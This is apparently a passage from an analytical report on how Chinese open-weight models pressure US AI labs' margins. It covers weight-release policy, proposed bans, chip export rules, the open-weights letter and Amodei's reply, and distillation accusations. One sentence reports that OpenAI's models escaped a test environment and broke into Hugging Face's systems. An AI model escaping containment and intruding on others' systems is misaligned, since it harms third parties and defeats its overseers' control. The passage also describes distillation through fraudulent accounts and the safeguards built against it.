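Alibaba has gone further by withholding the weights of its best model. In August it released the weights of Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but in mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, closed, so this isn't a complete change of policy. Not all the other labs have followed. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch.

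Withholding weights wouldn't end the pressure on US labs' margins, because a closed Chinese model can still compete on price. But it would shut out the many American companies that use Chinese models only on American servers, unless the lab licensed an American host. It would also let the lab set the price.

Labs could also keep publishing weights but wait longer after launch to do so. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launch, which was 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. If Moonshot had waited three months, the lag behind the closed model would have been about 142 days, even though K3.1 Pro would have been just as good.

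### American open models as substitutes

If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, American companies could fill some of the gap. Meta calls Muse Spark Open, released in October, the most capable American open-weight model to date. But by Raschka's figures, the best American open model was about six months behind the closed frontier in December, compared with about three months for K3.1 Pro.

Closed labs could then charge a premium for a new model for about twice as long, so they would need to earn only about half as much per month to recover its development cost. This assumes the model earns nothing extra once its lead ends.

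The supply of American open models isn't guaranteed either. Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after launching Muse Wonder, a closed model it wants to sell. Patience points out that Meta has no cloud business or business sales force to help it sell Muse Wonder, and that Muse Spark Open will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs. If Muse Wonder sells badly, Meta will have a reason to stop releasing free models that compete with it.

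### Why old weights lose force

Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself, while labs keep improving their closed models. In the earlier example, K3 succeeded on 80% of tasks and a closed model on 90%, so a buyer who lost $20 from each failure would pay up to $2.94 per task for the closed model. If the closed model improves to 95% and K3 stays the same, the buyer would pay up to $3.94. K3's price doesn't limit what the closed lab can charge for tasks that K3 can't do at all.

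Closed labs also get better at doing the same work for less money. In July GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same as K3 on Epoch's index. By late September the agent job from the earlier examples cost $0.06 on GPT-6 Luna and $1.89 on K3. If the new Luna is at least as good as the old one and uses no more tokens, OpenAI was selling K3-level work for about a thirtieth of K3's price eight weeks after K3's weights came out. By then K3 had little effect on what OpenAI could charge for such work.

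The old weights still limit what OpenAI can charge. If every other cheap model disappeared and OpenAI raised Luna's price, customers could go back to K3 once the job cost more than $1.89. But OpenAI could raise the price thirtyfold before that happened, so the pressure to keep it low comes mainly from newer models.

Further training can make old weights useful for longer. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2's base model for an extra month. It says this raised the share of coding jobs the model completed by more than 50%. Cursor and Harvey have trained Kimi models further for their own products. American companies could therefore keep improving K3 for a while even if Moonshot stopped publishing weights, although larger companies that sell access to models would still need Moonshot's permission.

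## What law and policy could do to the competition

Governments can ease the pressure on closed labs by making Chinese models harder to use or build. They can also increase it by placing burdens on closed models that don't apply to open ones. The US government has done some of both.

| Measure | Latest reported status | Likely effect on the squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American companies using Chinese open models | No ban as of mid-October | Would weaken it |
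| Trade blacklisting of Chinese labs | A panel approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but the administration held off | Would weaken it |
| Ban on federal agencies buying Chinese models | Before Congress in October | Would weaken it slightly |
| Limits on Chinese labs' use of American chips abroad | Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November | Could weaken it over time |
| Action against distillation | Official accusations, but no comprehensive policy as of mid-October | Could weaken it over time |
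| Government review of models before release | Voluntary, for closed models only | Could strengthen it slightly |

### Limits on using Chinese models

Officials considered restricting Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but K3's launch revived the plans.

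A government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the government had neither listed Chinese labs over distillation nor broadly banned their models.

A ban on Chinese models could affect prices even though, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, enforcing it on files that anyone can download would be nearly impossible. Few customers are likely to run K3 themselves, and the American cloud companies and hosts that serve the rest would have to obey the law.

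A liability rule could have a similar effect without banning anything. The table uses the earlier example of a lab that sets one price for many buyers, where K3 succeeds on 80% of tasks and the lab's model on 90%. It shows what happens if insurance and security checks add 40 cents to each K3 task, or if a ban leaves buyers with an American open model that costs the same as K3 but succeeds on only 75% of tasks.

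| | Open model's price | Lab's best price | Lab's share of tasks | Lab's gross profit per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 without restrictions | $0.94 | $1.72 | 61% | $74 |
| K3 with a liability rule | $1.34 | $1.92 | 71% | $101 |
| K3 banned, weaker American model | $0.94 | $2.22 | 57% | $99 |

Either measure raises the lab's gross profit by about a third. But the example includes only one closed lab, and competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would reduce the gain.

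A ban would directly shift a modest amount of revenue. Chinese models accounted for about 3.6% of American companies' model spending in Menlo Ventures' September survey. If companies moved that spending to closed models, closed labs' revenue from those companies would rise by less than 4%. If companies bought as many tokens from closed models as they now use from Chinese ones, at the closed models' higher prices, the increase would still be less than the 23% estimated earlier for all open models.

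Congress has focused on government purchases. On 1 October two representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Cursor's Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, and Harvey's Tenet, built on K3, could lose federal customers if it passes. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose similar limits on the Defense Department and names Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. Zhou expects such rules to discourage contractors and regulated companies from using Chinese models too. A software company may not want to maintain one version for the government and another for everyone else.

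Other policies have favored open models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. They stayed off for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Nobody can switch off weights a company has already downloaded, which gives customers a reason to keep an open model available even if it saves them no money.

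The White House's August framework asks companies to submit closed models for review before release but explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release. Former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that this could give Chinese companies a "boost".

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 19 July, three days after K3's launch, the outside White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Reports of a possible ban followed the next day. On 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 companies and organizations, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

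The signatories argue that open weights let organizations build on advanced models without paying "frontier-model prices for every task". They want customers to save the most capable models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialized ones elsewhere, which amounts to routing. They also say open weights protect customers from depending on a single supplier and create competition in chips, clouds and applications as well as models.

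On safety, the letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws that one company would miss. If only a few closed models exist, a failure in any one of them also does more damage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's site on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it keeps secret.

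He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase this risk because safeguards are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using such models wouldn't help, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He instead wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

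Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagrees that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case.

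### Whether the warnings protect margins

Sacks's accusation has some support. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian told Axios that the labs' chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitive threat. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he says that was never his goal.

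The evidence about motives is thin, however. The source was anonymous and didn't say which labs had asked for bans. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI later signed the letter, bringing the total to 235 signatories. Google also signed. Anthropic didn't sign, but it wants mandatory tests for its own models as well. It also backed a petition asking the government to help develop tools to slow frontier AI development, which could delay its own products.

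The signatories have commercial interests too. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that the coding company Replit can save money by using these models. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the "price pressure" from Chinese models. Telnyx, another signatory, already relies on Z.ai's models. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

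A lab's commercial interest is a good reason not to take its word that K3 is dangerous, but it doesn't change what someone could do with K3 after removing its safeguards. Independent tests are better evidence. In the joint British and American hacking test described earlier, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, far less often than the best American models did with their safeguards off. K3 therefore has some dangerous ability, and its release can't be undone, but the closed models would be more dangerous if their safeguards failed.

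Closed models have also caused harm without anyone stealing them. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). That supports the letter's claim that closed models aren't inherently safe. An article in Just Security recommends regular joint tests with allied governments, partly because they would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss any restrictions as protectionism.

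The proposed measures are easier to judge than the motives behind them. A ban on business use would help closed labs' margins but, if Amodei is right, would do little for safety. The chip controls and measures against distillation that he supports could do more for safety, but they would also help Anthropic keep its lead.

### Chip export controls

The newest restriction is a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to block Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced American chips outside China, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). Data centers and chip exporters must check whether anyone in China or another country under an American arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because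 the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with pending sales have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The rule doesn't affect weights that Chinese labs have already published. American hosts can keep running K3 on American chips, even if Moonshot lacks the chips to serve all its customers. A chip shortage may even encourage Chinese labs to keep publishing weights and to charge foreign hosts for serving the customers the labs can't serve themselves.

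Over time, though, the rule could slow the training of new models. Closed labs would then stay ahead for longer and could recover a model's cost more easily. Zhipu's large chip purchases and its use of Chinese-made chips suggest the effect could be smaller.

Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Even if he is right, Chinese labs only have to stay close behind the American ones to squeeze their margins, and he thinks distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months.

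### The distillation allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it says the labs gained access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts.

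Anthropic says data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* came out.

In July, Trump administration official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Anthropic's Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Fable 5 came out in June and was offline for nearly three weeks, so Moonshot had less than four weeks of access before launching K3. Moonshot could have used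 Fable 5's outputs late in K3's training, but older Claude models would have been available for much longer.

On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of model distillation and said it was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic put Moonshot's exchanges at more than 23 million from May to July and Alibaba's at more than 151 million. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

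Distillation is a normal technique that labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission. Axios notes that critics call Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. The letter's signatories and Amodei both favor targeted measures against unlawful copying. But labs' terms of service have banned distillation by competitors for years, and these terms are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing that uses false accounts.

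### How much copying saves

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that each exchange might contain 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would come to 230 to 575 billion tokens. Even if all were output tokens billed at Fable 5's list price, they would have cost about $12 million to $29 million. Zhipu spent more than ten times as much on research in half a year.

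The saving is smaller than this comparison suggests. A lab still has to choose useful examples and train its own model, and copying another model's answers sometimes makes the new one worse. Much of the best models' ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts. Another model's outputs can't replace that computation. In February Interconnects judged that distillation helped Chinese labs but wasn't crucial. Anthropic's later figures are much higher, but they are counts of exchanges, which don't measure how much K3 gained.

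If copying does matter a lot, a squeeze on the leader could also slow the follower. Suppose the leading lab's model improves by 14 points a year on Epoch's index and the follower trails by 5 points, as K3 trailed Fable 5. The follower gains 6 points a year from its own research and the rest from copying, which helps more when the leader is further ahead:

*Follower's yearly progress = 6 points + 1.6 × gap in points*

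The table shows where the two labs end up if lower margins force the leader to spend less on research, or if better defences make copying half as effective.

| | Progress of both labs per year | Gap | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14 points | 5 points | 4.3 months |
| Leader spends less on research | 10 points | 2.5 points | 3.0 months |
| Copying works half as well | 14 points | 10 points | 8.6 months |

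If the leader slows down, the follower eventually slows to the same pace, because it has less to copy. But the gap between them shrinks, so the leader has less time to charge a premium. The squeeze on its margins therefore continues while both labs improve more slowly.

The outcome depends on how fast the follower can improve through its own research. If that research added 12 points a year, the follower would overtake a leader that had slowed to 10 points a year. If only one closed lab cut its research, the follower could copy another lab's models instead.

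Anthropic has tried to make copying less effective. In October it said that new safeguards had cut the reasoning text available to distillers by 90 to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to Zhou, which lost it some revenue. K3.1 Pro came out the same month, probably too soon for the safeguards to have affected it much. Anthropic has asked other American labs and cloud companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise turn to their models.
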